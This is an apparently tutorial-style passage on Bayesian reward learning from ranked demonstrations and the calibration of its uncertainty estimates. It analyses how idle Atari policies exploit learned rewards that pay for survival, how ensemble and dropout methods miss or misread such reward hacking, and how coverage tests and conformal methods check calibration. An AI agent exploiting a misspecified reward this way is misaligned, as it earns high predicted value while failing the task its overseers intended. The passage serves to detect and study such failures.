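Brown and colleagues trained a Breakout policy on the MAP reward, the most probable reward in the posterior. Of the policies they compared, it had the highest average score, 401 points, about ten times that of checkpoint D. It also had the worst lower quantile, −370.2.

Brown and colleagues attribute the MAP policy's poor lower quantile to the demonstrations. The best demonstration scored 32 points, and none reached the top layers of bricks. The rankings therefore cannot rule out a reward that favors hitting only the lower layers, and the MAP policy does badly under such a reward. The per-step figures are consistent with this explanation. The MAP policy earns 46 points per 1,000 steps, compared with D's 40. Its mean predicted reward per step is 82% of D's, but the standard deviation per step is seven times as large.

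Elapsed time is another possible explanation. The MAP policy's games last 8,780 steps on average, nearly nine times as long as D's, so features that track time could reach values that no demonstration contained. Nobody has separated the two explanations. An easy start would be to compare the first 1,000 steps of the MAP policy's games with its later play. If the spread were already large before the player reached the upper bricks, the lack of demonstrations of those bricks could not be the main cause.

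The lecture slides *GANs, Adversarial IRL, and Bayesian Reward Learning* reproduce the Breakout results and label them "High uncertainty about true performance!" This is the right way to read the −370.2, which reflects a lack of evidence about this kind of play and is not a forecast of failure. A cautious user might still refuse to deploy the policy, but would be wrong to call it a reward hack.

### The Breakout idle policy sits on the boundary

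In Breakout, the No-Op policy never releases the ball. Brown and colleagues describe it as high-risk, but its lower quantile is 1.0, above checkpoint A's 0.5. Ranking by that quantile would put No-Op ahead of A, even though A scores 1.9 points and No-Op never plays. Per 1,000 steps, No-Op's quantile is 0.1, lower than those of all four checkpoints, including A's 2.5. Its mean per step is also lower than theirs.

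The result depends on how long the researchers ran the game. They evaluated No-Op over 7,000 steps here, but over 99,994 in Beam Rider and Seaquest. With the same average features over 99,994 steps, its lower quantile would have been about 14, more than twice D's 6.2. No-Op's mean is 1.69 standard deviations above zero, just over the 1.645 needed for a positive lower quantile, so a longer game raises that quantile.

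The outcome was reversed in the 2019 version. Brown and Niekum ran the idle Breakout policy for the full 99,994 steps and found a mean of 6,256.2 and a lower quantile of −134.9, which they presented as evidence that the quantile can detect reward hacking. The MAP policy, which scored 419.7 points, had a mean of 2,030.4 and a quantile of 75.7, which gave no sign of reward hacking.

That success looks fragile. In 2019, the idle policy's mean was 1.61 standard deviations above zero and the MAP policy's was 1.71. These similar ratios fell on opposite sides of the threshold, and the long episodes turned the small difference into a large gap. After the 2020 changes to the features, the normalisation and the prior, the MAP policy had the negative quantile instead, even though both versions used the same 12 demonstrations.

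### A hack that nearly every sampled reward approves

In Seaquest, the idle policy has a predicted mean of 2,471.6 and a lower quantile of 842.5. Both are far above D's 55.8 and 25.3, although D scored 887.6 points and the idle policy scored none. Someone who used either number to choose between the two would pick the idle policy.

The idle policy's mean is 24.7 per 1,000 steps in Seaquest, compared with 1.0 in Beam Rider. Its standard deviation is almost the same in both games, at 9.9 per 1,000 steps in Seaquest. Free directions cannot produce a nonzero mean, so much of an idle Seaquest game must have features similar to those of the demonstrations.

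A constant reward of 0.025 per step reproduces most of the Seaquest predictions:

| Policy | Steps | 0.025 × steps | Predicted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,077.8 | 26.9 | 24.3 |
| B | 2,214.1 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| C | 2,248.5 | 56.2 | 56.0 |
| D | 2,264.5 | 56.6 | 55.8 |
| No-Op | 99,994.0 | 2,499.9 | 2,471.6 |

On these five policies, the average reward adds a nearly constant amount at each step, so it mostly measures how long an episode lasts. If better demonstrations last longer, such a reward fits the rankings well, and they give the posterior no evidence against it. Uncertainty about the size of the constant changes only how much each step is worth, so the lower quantile also rises with every extra step.

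*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes the same problem for single reward functions. On three benchmark tasks, rewards learned from large numbers of preferences predicted held-out preferences accurately but led to poor policies when an agent optimised them. One factor it examines is distractor features, which correlate with good behaviour without causing it, as survival does here. A posterior helps only if some of its rewards put little weight on the distractor.

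Survival is a common distractor in imitation learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that some methods use a reward formula that can produce only positive values, so the agent receives a bonus for every step it survives. In the experiments of *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents trained on always-positive rewards failed to learn the task in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. The linear reward in Bayesian REX can be negative, so its formula doesn't force this outcome, but the requirement that the worst demonstration have a non-negative return makes it more likely.

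Dividing by length helps a little in Seaquest. The idle policy's lower quantile is 8.4 per 1,000 steps, below A's 10.0 and D's 11.2, but its mean per step is higher than that of A, B or D. A lower quantile 16% below the weakest checkpoint's would hardly alarm anyone who didn't already know that the policy scores nothing.

The missed hack did not ruin the policies that Brown and colleagues trained on the learned rewards. The policies scored 606 and 735 points in Seaquest and never settled on idling, although its value under the average reward is 44 times D's. A different training algorithm or a longer run might have found the idling strategy.

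### What an ensemble and dropout make of the same policies

Brown and colleagues repeated the evaluations with an ensemble of five reward networks and with a network that uses dropout, the two substitutes for a posterior that take less computation. The table shows how many of the 30 checkpoint pairs each method orders correctly and in how many of the five games it rates No-Op below checkpoint A.

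| Method | Pairs correct, mean | Pairs correct, 0.05 quantile | No-Op below A, mean | No-Op below A, 0.05 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 29 | 29 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Ensemble | 22 | 14 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 30 | 30 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Of the three methods, dropout is the best at ranking the checkpoints but the worst at rejecting the idle policy, and the reverse is true of the ensemble. A method's success at ranking ordinary policies is therefore little evidence that it will reject a policy that exploits the reward.

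The ensemble's perfect record against No-Op is less impressive in detail. These are its figures for Seaquest, after the researchers subtracted each network's average prediction for policy A:

| Seaquest policy | True score | Ensemble mean | Ensemble 0.05 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 321.0 | 0.0 | −320.9 |
| B | 826.6 | −425.2 | −889.3 |
| C | 863.4 | −336.7 | −784.3 |
| D | 884.4 | −386.3 | −837.3 |
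| No-Op | 0.0 | −19,817.9 | −28,209.7 |

The ensemble places the idle policy far below the others, but it also places A, the weakest player, above the three better ones. Both results would follow if the networks gave a negative reward for most steps. No-Op lasts 98,916 steps longer than A, and a reward of −0.2 for each extra step would lower its value by about 19,800. The same reward would put B, C and D below A as well, because they also survive longer. The ensemble probably gives the idle policy a low value in Seaquest for some reason other than its idleness.

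The way the five networks were trained could explain this. Comparisons between snippets of equal length don't determine the constant reward c that a network adds at every step, so each network can end up with a different c. Subtracting the prediction for policy A from the prediction for an episode of length T leaves a term c·(T − T_A), where T_A is the length of A's episodes. For a long episode, this term can be much larger than the rest of the difference.

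The ensemble does better when episode length cannot explain the result. In Enduro, the idle car and policy A both run for about 3,322 steps, and the ensemble scores the idle car 1,618 below A. In Beam Rider, it gives the idle policy a mean of −1,000 and ranks A to D correctly by the mean, although its lower quantile is worst for D. The Breakout results are harder to use because the printed mean is below the 5% quantile for the two policies trained on the learned reward. That would require a few very large negative returns, so a misprint seems more likely.

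Dropout behaves much like Bayesian REX in Beam Rider, where the idle policy has a mean of 171.2 and a lower quantile of −3,385.7. It also rejects No-Op in Space Invaders, but it misses it badly in the other games:

| Game | No-Op mean | No-Op 0.05 quantile | D mean | D 0.05 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 6,050.7 | 3,912.4 | 56.0 | 28.5 |
| Enduro | 1,084.1 | 849.8 | 663.3 | 422.3 |
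| Seaquest | 16,211.1 | 10,478.5 | 279.6 | 214.2 |

Even after dividing by episode length, the idle policy has a higher mean and a higher lower quantile than D in all three games. Enduro is the clearest failure because the idle car's episode is shorter than D's, yet dropout gives it twice D's lower quantile. Dropout's reward evidently includes something that an idle car collects faster than a racing one.

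The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the uncertainty method. The dropout network had no label-free training tasks, so it learned different features. Each method has only one published run per game, and the Breakout idle policy ran for 99,994 steps in the ensemble and dropout tests but 7,000 in the Bayesian REX test. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) nevertheless reached a compatible conclusion, finding that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

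A test with No-Op also catches only one of two opposite errors. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, tests for both. In its EarlyTerm tasks, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. A method biased towards long episodes does well in the first and badly in the second, and a method biased towards short ones does the opposite. The Atari equivalent would be to evaluate both No-Op and a policy that loses as quickly as possible. A reward that penalizes every step would overrate the losing policy.

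### Working out what a bad tail means

The Beam Rider hack and the good Breakout policy both have a positive mean, a large negative quantile and a ratio of mean to standard deviation well below one, so the two summary numbers are not enough to tell them apart. A sensible approach is to run the checks that need the fewest resources first.

1. **Compare values per step.** Divide the mean and the lower quantile by the episode length, and repeat the evaluation with all policies cut to the same number of steps. If the policy's high mean disappears, as it does in Beam Rider, the policy owed it to survival. If the mean per step stays close to that of ordinary good play, as it does for the Breakout MAP policy, the spread needs another explanation.

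2. **Split the feature counts into familiar and unfamiliar parts.** Find the combination of the 12 demonstrations' feature sums that comes closest to the policy's feature counts, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. The remainder is the unfamiliar part. Multiply each part separately by the sampled weights and compare the spreads. A large spread from the remainder means that the demonstrations contain little evidence about this behaviour.

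3. **Find the features that produce the low values.** Average the weights of the sampled rewards near the 5% quantile and subtract the average weights of the whole posterior. Multiplying each difference by the policy's count for that feature shows how much the feature contributes to the gap between the mean and the quantile.

4. **Watch the relevant parts of the episodes.** Score each recorded state with the weight differences from step 3, and view the stretches with the most negative scores together with a random selection of the rest. This avoids sitting through 99,994 steps of an idle game.

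The parcel robot's fast policy illustrates the third step. It delivers 30 parcels and crosses the grass 20 times a day. Its value is 20.3 on average and 2.0 under the worst of the five rewards, a gap of 18.3. The average weights are 0.864 for parcels and −0.28 for grass, while the worst reward's weights are 0.6 and −0.8. Parcels therefore account for (0.864 − 0.6) × 30 = 7.9 of the gap, and grass accounts for (−0.28 + 0.8) × 20 = 10.4. Driving on the grass is the behaviour to examine because it causes more than half of the gap.

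The 64 Atari features have no such names. In Enduro, Brown and colleagues plotted them alongside a recorded game and noticed that some rose when the agent passed a car and others fell when a car passed the agent. In Space Invaders, the image reconstructed from the features tracked the enemy ships but seemed to omit the player's ship. Such plots give a rough idea of what a feature responds to. The state scores in step 4 are usually easier to interpret because they point to moments in the game.

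The viewer then has to decide whether the policy is doing the task. A ship that sits idle or shuttles between two firing lanes is clearly exploiting the reward, and the viewer can reject the policy whatever its mean. A player that clears bricks no demonstration reached is only doing something unfamiliar. If the viewer can't tell, the decision should wait until someone has ranked one of the policy's episodes against the demonstrations, because drawing more samples from the same posterior adds no new evidence.

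Policies with good lower quantiles should also be inspected this way. Checking only policies with poor lower quantiles would miss the Seaquest idle policy, whose episode is 44 times as long as D's and whose predicted mean is 44 times as high. When a policy's episode length or predicted value is far beyond anything in the demonstrations, someone should watch it play before relying on its predicted mean or lower quantile.

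## Measuring and correcting the calibration of reward uncertainty

A method is calibrated if its stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so that the true value falls below its 5% quantiles about 5% of the time. Because calibration is defined over many cases, it can't be measured from a single policy with a single true reward. Watching a policy play can show whether its behaviour is acceptable, but not whether the method's 5% quantiles are calibrated.

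### Rewards, policy values and tails

Researchers can check the calibration of a method's estimates of the reward in one state, the value of a policy, and the tail of that value's distribution. A method can be well calibrated for one of these but not for another.

Suppose a policy passes through 100 states, and the reward in each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are perfectly correlated, as when they all come from one wrong feature weight, the policy's value has a standard deviation of 100. A method that gets each state's reward distribution right but treats the errors as independent will report a standard deviation of 10. Its 90% intervals for single rewards contain the truth 90% of the time, but its 90% interval for the policy's value does so only 13% of the time.

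An interval with correct coverage can still misstate tail risk. A 90% interval should miss the true value in 10% of cases, ideally half on each side. If all the misses are on the low side, the coverage is still correct, but the true value falls below the supposed 5% quantile twice as often as it should. CVaR also depends on how far below the quantile the bad values lie, which counting misses does not measure.

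### The basic coverage test

The usual test uses simulated people whose rewards the experimenter knows.

1. Draw a true reward at random.
2. Simulate a demonstrator or judge who acts on that reward.
3. Give the learner the resulting data, but not the reward.
4. Let the learner choose a policy and state an interval or quantile.
5. Check it against the true reward, and repeat with a new one.

Coverage is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. With 200 repetitions and a true coverage of 95%, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so a result between 92% and 98% is consistent with correct calibration. *Bayesian Inference for Estimating Generation Costs in Electricity Markets* (2026), a paper from outside reinforcement learning, uses 4,096 simulated cases, which reduces the standard error to about 0.3 points. It also measures coverage at every level instead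 of only one. This can reveal a problem in the tails, such as when a method's 50% intervals contain the true value half the time but its 99% intervals contain it only 90% of the time.

When steps 1 and 2 use the same prior and demonstrator model as the learner, an exact posterior must pass the test. *Calibration procedures for approximate Bayesian credible sets* (2018) uses this fact to measure how much coverage an approximate posterior loses. A failure then points to a problem in the approximation or the code. Passing shows that the computation works, but not that real people resemble the simulated ones. To find out how much the assumptions matter, the experimenter has to change the simulated person and leave the learner unchanged.

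### Accuracy and tightness in 200 gridworlds

Brown and Niekum tested their bounds on policy loss in 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types, and a move went in the intended direction 70% of the time. They drew the terrain weights at random, with absolute values summing to one, and generated 100-step demonstrations from the optimal policy. They define a bound's accuracy as the share of worlds in which it exceeds the true loss, and its error as the bound minus the true loss. A small positive error means the bound is tight.

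The table compares their bounds with an older one by Syed and Schapire. The older bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples can be from its expected value. All the bounds apply to policies from the Projection algorithm, an early IRL method for matching the demonstrator's feature counts.

| Bound | Average error, 1 demo | 5 demos | 9 demos | Average accuracy |
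|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 1.00 |

The older bound's perfect accuracy is worthless here. The best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 in reward, and with γ = 0.9 the discounted total of such differences is at most 10. Anyone could announce a bound of 10 without seeing a demonstration and be right in every world. The older bound would need 204 demonstrations to get below 10, and Brown and Niekum calculate that it would need 23,146 to reach 0.94. (The formula in their appendix gives about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, but 102 is equally useless.)

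A single score can combine accuracy and tightness. For a 95% upper bound b on a loss L, the pinball loss is 0.05 × (b − L) if the bound holds and 0.95 × (L − b) if it fails. With a true loss of 0.2, a bound of 10 scores 0.49, a bound of 1 scores 0.04, and a bound of 0.1, which is too low, scores 0.095. The true 95% quantile has the lowest average score.

An accuracy of 0.98 is close to what an exact posterior would give. With 495 samples, the bound on the 0.95-VaR should hold 96.4% of the time and the bound on the 0.99-VaR 99.6%. Accuracy can also exceed these figures because an optimal policy has zero loss, so any bound on its loss holds.

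The conditions were favourable, though, because the learner's prior matched the distribution the researchers drew the weights from, the demonstrations were optimal, and the learner assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator (c = 100).

In another experiment, Brown and Niekum took the optimal policy for the true reward and replaced its action with a worse one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration, every bound except the 0.99-VaR became less accurate as the policy got worse, including the absolute worst-case bound. With nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95% even for the worst policy. The bounds could lose some accuracy here even with an exact posterior, because the Bayesian guarantee covers policies chosen from the data, and these policies were built from the true reward, which the learner could not see.

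### ValueWalk, QVIRL and AVRIL on 100 gridworlds

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested the calibration of individual rewards on 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds. In each world, the learner received five demonstrations of five steps each and was given the demonstrator's rationality parameter, which was 2. They used ValueWalk, the MCMC method, as the reference for the two faster variational methods, QVIRL and AVRIL.

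| Method | True reward inside 90% interval | Expert's action probability inside 90% interval | Log density of the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 91.0% | −2.43 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 91.3% | −2.44 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | 72.7% | −7.57 |

The log density scores a method by how much probability density it gives the true reward, so it penalizes both intervals that are too wide and intervals that miss the true reward.

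The first two methods are well calibrated by this measure, but much of that calibration comes from the prior. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states. The researchers drew each reward from a normal distribution with mean −1 and, judging by the log densities, a standard deviation of 3. They gave the learner the same distribution as its prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have 90% coverage. Its average log density would be about −2.52, only slightly worse than QVIRL's.

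An average over states can also hide errors in the states that matter most. When building each world, Bajgar and colleagues made the tenth of states with the highest rewards terminal, along with a random tenth of all states. The prior does not account for this link between reward and termination. Its 90% interval contains the true reward in about 94% of non-terminal states but only about 71% of terminal ones. The researchers do not report coverage separately for the two groups.

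#### From good reward coverage to policy value

The same experiment shows that reward coverage can reveal little about a policy's value. The researchers rescaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100 under the true reward. A policy trained on ValueWalk's mean reward scored 75.4 on average, but its predicted mean was 112.1, higher than any policy could achieve.

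Part of this gap may come from the rescaling, which divides by a quantity that depends on the true reward. Another likely cause is the prior, which allows a non-terminal state to have a very high reward even though the construction of the worlds rules this out. A policy can plan to stay in such a state and collect the reward at every step, so small errors in the upper tail of individual rewards become large errors in predicted value.

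QVIRL represented the tail less accurately than its reward coverage suggests. Bajgar and colleagues trained policies to maximize CVaR over the worst 10% of rewards, then measured that CVaR under ValueWalk's posterior. The policy trained on ValueWalk's own samples reached 62.1. The one trained on QVIRL's distribution reached 49.7, barely above the 49.0 of a QVIRL policy trained on the mean. The researchers conclude that QVIRL represents the tail less faithfully than the mean.

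#### Why AVRIL is overconfident

AVRIL is overconfident because it makes a single estimate of each action value, so the weight λ sets the width of its distribution. Even when Bajgar and colleagues chose the λ that brought AVRIL closest to ValueWalk on ten separate gridworlds, the distribution contained the true reward only 52.1% of the time.

Some of AVRIL's distributions must be much worse than others. If its errors were normally distributed and its intervals were all too narrow by the same factor, making them 2.3 times as wide would restore 90% coverage. Under those assumptions, however, its log density would be about −3.8, far better than the actual −7.57. In the nine-state example from the same paper, with λ = 0.2, the standard deviation was below 0.2 in five states where it should have been between 40 and 64. The reward estimates also stayed close to the prior's mean. Widening every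 interval by the same factor would leave the worst ones nearly as misleading.

### When the assumed rationality is wrong

A real demonstrator's rationality parameter, c, is usually unknown. Brown and Niekum tested the effect of guessing it wrongly, using a demonstrator who took the optimal action 80% of the time and a random action otherwise. At c = 50, the 0.95-VaR bound often fell below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were still tighter than the absolute worst-case bound. The bounds became tighter as c increased, so choosing c by tightness alone would have led to the worst setting. Earlier work on expert demonstrations had used values between 25 and 500.

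At c = 50, a single mistake can make the true reward look almost impossible and move the posterior to rewards that make the mistake look sensible. With four actions to choose from, this demonstrator takes the best one 85% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time, so the best action is 17 times as likely as a given mistake. If that mistake lowers value by 0.5, the softmax model makes the best action 12 times as likely as the mistake when c = 5, but 72 billion times as likely when c = 50. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed rationality rises.

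No single c describes this demonstrator well, because its random slips are equally common whether they lose a lot of reward or a little, while the softmax assigns lower probability to slips that lose more. The researchers had also removed repeated state-action pairs from the data, because frequent pairs dominated the likelihood. Removing repeats gives an accidental action the same weight as the right action taken ten times in the same state, which probably makes a low c work better than it otherwise would.

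Underestimating a demonstrator's rationality is usually safer than overestimating it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that it did less harm, partly because a high assumed value concentrates the posterior on a few rewards and makes the learner less cautious. Bajgar and colleagues tested four assumed values on each of four types of demonstrator. With little data, QVIRL predicted the demonstrator's best action most accurately when it assumed too low a value, and with more data a slight underestimate was still better than an overestimate. They did not measure reward coverage. But a very low value makes the demonstrations less informative, and at zero they have no effect, so the posterior is just the prior.

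#### Estimating the rationality parameter

The most direct way to estimate β is to give the person practice comparisons with a known reward. If they pick the better trajectory 90% of the time when the gap in return is 2, the Bradley–Terry model gives β = ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.1. This value applies to the real task only if the person is about as careful there and the learned reward has the same scale as the practice reward.

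Another option is to estimate β from the same data as the reward. Brown and Niekum point to earlier work by Zheng, Liu and Ni that does this with expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. That work used many demonstrations of varying quality, and it was unclear whether a few similar ones would suffice. A fully Bayesian treatment would put a prior on β and average over it, which Bajgar and colleagues suggest as future work for QVIRL.

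Fitting β by maximum likelihood to the training preferences can fail when those preferences contain no mistakes. In the Atari experiments with Bayesian REX, all 66 preferences were correct. If any reward in the model ranks all the demonstrations correctly, the likelihood under that reward keeps rising as β grows, so maximum likelihood would choose an infinite β. Fitting β to held-out comparisons avoids this, because the learner will get some of them wrong and a very large β sharply lowers the likelihood when it does.

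### Wrong models of the person

Changing β changes how often the model predicts mistakes, but not what kind it predicts. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* surveys several ways people depart from the standard models. They often discount hyperbolically, meaning they are very impatient over short delays but much less so over long ones, and they often avoid risks that would benefit them on average. The paper cites experiments in which an inaccurate model of human choice produced large errors in the inferred reward, and a more accurate one reduced them.

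A model can also be wrong about which options the person considered. Suppose someone takes the parcel robot's short route because they have never heard of the long one. The softmax model treats this as a choice between the two and infers that driving on grass is fairly harmless. Ten more deliveries by the same person strengthen this inference, and the lower quantile for the short route rises with each one.

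#### How large the error can get

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the person follows one behavioural model and the learner assumes another. Their distance measure ranges from 0, only if both rewards rank every policy in the same order, to 1, if the rewards are exact opposites after removing differences that don't affect the ranking.

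Their result for the discount factor is striking. For the standard models, no error in γ is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5. Potential shaping explains why. A learner that assumes a discount factor γ₁ cannot detect an added term γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s). If the person actually discounts by γ₂, the added terms sum to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁).

The first part is the same for every policy that starts in s₀, but the second depends on the states the policy visits. Even if the gap between γ₁ and γ₂ is tiny, Φ can be arbitrarily large, so the error can still reverse the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the assumed transition probabilities.

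Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. If a reward differs only slightly between actions, both it and its negative produce nearly random behaviour under the softmax model, so a slight error in measuring that behaviour can make the inferred reward the negative of the true one. Normalizing the size of the reward doesn't always remove the problem, because a shaping term can make up most of the size without affecting behaviour.

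These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including ones that any sensible prior would rule out, so the results don't predict that a typical posterior will be badly wrong. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of rewards could avoid some of these cases, as long as the true reward remains in the set. The results do show that a nearly correct model of the person doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward.

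#### Why theory and experiment seem to disagree about β

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) seems to contradict the gridworld experiment. It showed that a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies, however wrong it is. A learner that assumes twice the true β infers differences in value half as large.

Halving the values doesn't change the ranking, but it halves every predicted loss, so an upper bound on the loss comes out much too low. If the learner fixes the scale of the weights, as Brown and Niekum do, it cannot compensate for a wrong β by rescaling them, and the error distorts the relative weights or the width of the posterior instead. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows the person's exact policy and that this policy is a softmax, and neither is true for a demonstrator who slips at random.

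If the softmax model of a person's choices is correct and data is unlimited, the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, not only the best one. The extra information comes from how often the person makes each mistake, which is the hardest part of the model to trust.

According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner with a general preference for simple explanations cannot recover both the reward and the model of the person from a single set of behaviour. Learning both requires an added assumption or another kind of data, such as practice tasks with known rewards.

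### Missing features and priors that data cannot correct

More data cannot make up for a missing feature. If the parcel robot's features don't include noise, and some owners live next to a hospital, the posterior may become very narrow around weights that all ignore noise, and more deliveries will narrow it further. To estimate the effect on calibration in simulation, the experimenter draws true rewards that use an extra feature, hides that feature from the learner, and runs the coverage test as before. The result depends on how the extra feature correlates with the known ones in the demonstrations and in the new policy. If the correlation is the same in both, the known features may stand in for the missing one, and the problem appears only when a policy changes the correlation.

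Priors cause a similar problem in states that no demonstration reaches or affects, because the posterior there is the same as the prior. If the prior has a standard deviation of 3 but rewards in such states vary with a standard deviation of 6, the 90% interval contains the true reward only 59% of the time. More demonstrations of the same kind don't change this figure. A prior that gives some rewards zero probability, like the restriction on the worst Atari demonstration, is even harder to correct, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a probability from zero.

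To find out how much of a policy's lower quantile comes from the prior, one can double the prior's width, refit the posterior and recompute the quantile. If the quantile falls sharply, most of the uncertainty comes from the prior, and the prior's width needs justification from earlier tasks or from people who know the domain.

### Recalibrating after fitting

#### Adjusting the temperature

Temperature methods change the weight of the data by raising the likelihood to a power ω, which gives a tempered posterior proportional to P(D | R)^ω P(R). Setting ω below one weakens the evidence and usually widens the distribution. For the 12 ranked Atari demonstrations, ω = 1/6 would make the 66 pairs count as 11, the number of neighbouring pairs needed to fix the order. This correction is rough, but it is easier to defend than treating all 66 pairs as independent judgements.

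One way to choose ω is to maximize the probability of held-out preferences. The held-out set should compare new trajectories, because if the trajectories also appear in the training data, the other pairs in the ranking partly determine the held-out preference. Choosing ω this way improves the prediction of similar judgements but does not guarantee any particular coverage for the reward.

Choosing ω for coverage requires repeated cases or an estimate of how much the answer varies between data sets. *Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) tried a formula and a bootstrap, which refits the estimate on resampled data, on nine synthetic data sets. Both generally brought the coverage of 95% intervals close to 95%, and the formula needed less computation. In that problem, the data determine the quantity of interest. In reward learning, a bootstrap would miss any uncertainty that stays the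 same in every resample, such as uncertainty about the reward of a state that no demonstration reaches. Tempering cannot correct that uncertainty either, because the posterior for that state's reward equals the prior.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the errors on held-out cases instead of from a posterior. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the split version, which trains a predictor on one part of the data and measures its errors on a second part of n cases. For 90% coverage, the interval extends on each side of the prediction by the error ranked ⌈0.9(n + 1)⌉ from the smallest. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, the interval contains its outcome with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the predictor is poor, although the intervals will then be wide.

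This method is hard to use with small data sets because a 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out cases. With fewer, the interval is infinite. The 12 Atari demonstrations would not be enough even if all of them were held out. The 66 pairs cannot replace independent cases because they share trajectories.

A larger obstacle is that the method requires observed values of the outcome it predicts. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) builds intervals for a policy's return from recorded steps that include the reward. A learner with only demonstrations lacks the true returns needed to compute errors.

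Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, avoid this by predicting decisions instead of rewards. They study problems such as choosing a route, where a person's decision reveals something about the costs they have in mind. They estimate a unit weight vector from one part of the data and use the rest to choose an angle around it. The angle is wide enough that, with the required probability, the resulting cone contains weights that make the next person's decision optimal. They then choose the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over the cone.

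The cone is similar to the spread of weight vectors in Bayesian REX, but it is guaranteed only to contain some weights that explain the next decision, which may not be the true weights. Lin and colleagues also bound the loss under the true objective, but only by assuming a limit on how far people's average perception differs from it. If everyone overlooks the same danger, the cone can predict their decisions perfectly and still exclude the true objective.

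*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) applies a conformal construction to the hidden difference in reward between two language model answers. It needs no observed rewards, but its guarantee requires a correct model of how rewards produce preferences, which is the kind of assumption people use conformal methods to avoid.

#### What remains when the policy leaves the data

| Method | What it can guarantee | What happens with an unfamiliar policy |
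|---|---|---|
| Temperature fitted to held-out preferences | No coverage, only better predictions of similar judgements | The prior and the features determine the spread |
| Temperature fitted to simulated cases | Coverage on average over the simulated cases | Valid if the simulation includes such policies and its assumptions hold |
| Split conformal prediction | Coverage of the next observed outcome from the same distribution | No guarantee without correct reweighting |
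| Conformal inverse optimization | A set that explains the next decision from the same distribution | No guarantee for choices unlike the observed ones |

Reweighting gives more influence to held-out cases that resemble what the new policy will do. If an event is four times as likely under the new policy as in the data, its weight is 4. The weights have to be accurate, and if a few are much larger than the rest, the effective sample size is very small. Reweighting cannot help when the new policy does something that never occurs in the data. For example, the demonstrations include no idle Beam Rider games, so reweighting them cannot show what people would think of one.

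### What can be tested without the true reward

We can observe people's choices even when we can't observe their reward, so we can test the posterior's calibration on held-out comparisons. We use the posterior to predict each comparison and group the predictions by probability. If the model gives a particular answer about an 80% chance in each of 100 comparisons, people should choose that answer in roughly 80 of them. If they choose it in only 60, the model is overconfident about judgements of this kind.

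Held-out actions provide a similar check when rewards are learned from demonstrations. In Pong, QVIRL gave the expert's held-out actions an average log likelihood of −2.09, compared with −8.79 for AVRIL and −12.43 for IQ-Learn. QVIRL's figure accounts for uncertainty in the action values, while the others use point estimates, so its higher score reflects both more accurate estimates and less confident predictions.

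A method can predict behaviour well even when its reward distribution is wrong. In the 100 gridworlds, QVIRL's predicted policy was on average 0.21 away from ValueWalk's, and AVRIL's was 0.25 away, on a scale from 0 to 1. These distances are similar, but AVRIL's reward intervals missed the true reward nearly five times as often as QVIRL's. In the nine-state example, AVRIL's action predictions also agreed with the data, although its reward distribution had collapsed.

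The most informative comparisons include the policy whose worst case is being estimated. In Seaquest, nearly every sampled reward function assigns a higher return to idling than to the best checkpoint's play. If the posterior were calibrated, such a one-sided prediction would rarely be wrong, so even one viewer preferring the checkpoint's play is strong evidence against the model. Comparisons between ordinary checkpoints would not reveal this error.

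Repeating the analysis with other settings can reveal fragile results, but agreement among the runs does not prove calibration, because they may all lack the same feature.

Directly testing the coverage of a tail bound requires many tasks in which someone eventually learns the true value. By Wilks' formula, if the bound holds in all of 59 independent tasks, we can be 95% confident that it holds at least 95% of the time. Showing 99% coverage with the same confidence takes 299 tasks without a failure. A company that equips robots for hundreds of owners might collect such a record. For one robot with one owner, there is only one true reward, so the stated 5% failure rate has to rest on simulations, similar cases and the model of the person.

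## Asking for more data where the predicted worst case is poor

Rejecting every policy with a poor lower quantile of predicted return would reject the best Breakout player that Brown and colleagues trained. If someone instead ranks one of the policy's episodes against the demonstrations, that single ranking can show whether the policy is exploiting the learned reward or succeeding in an unfamiliar way.

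### One ranked episode per doubtful policy in Breakout

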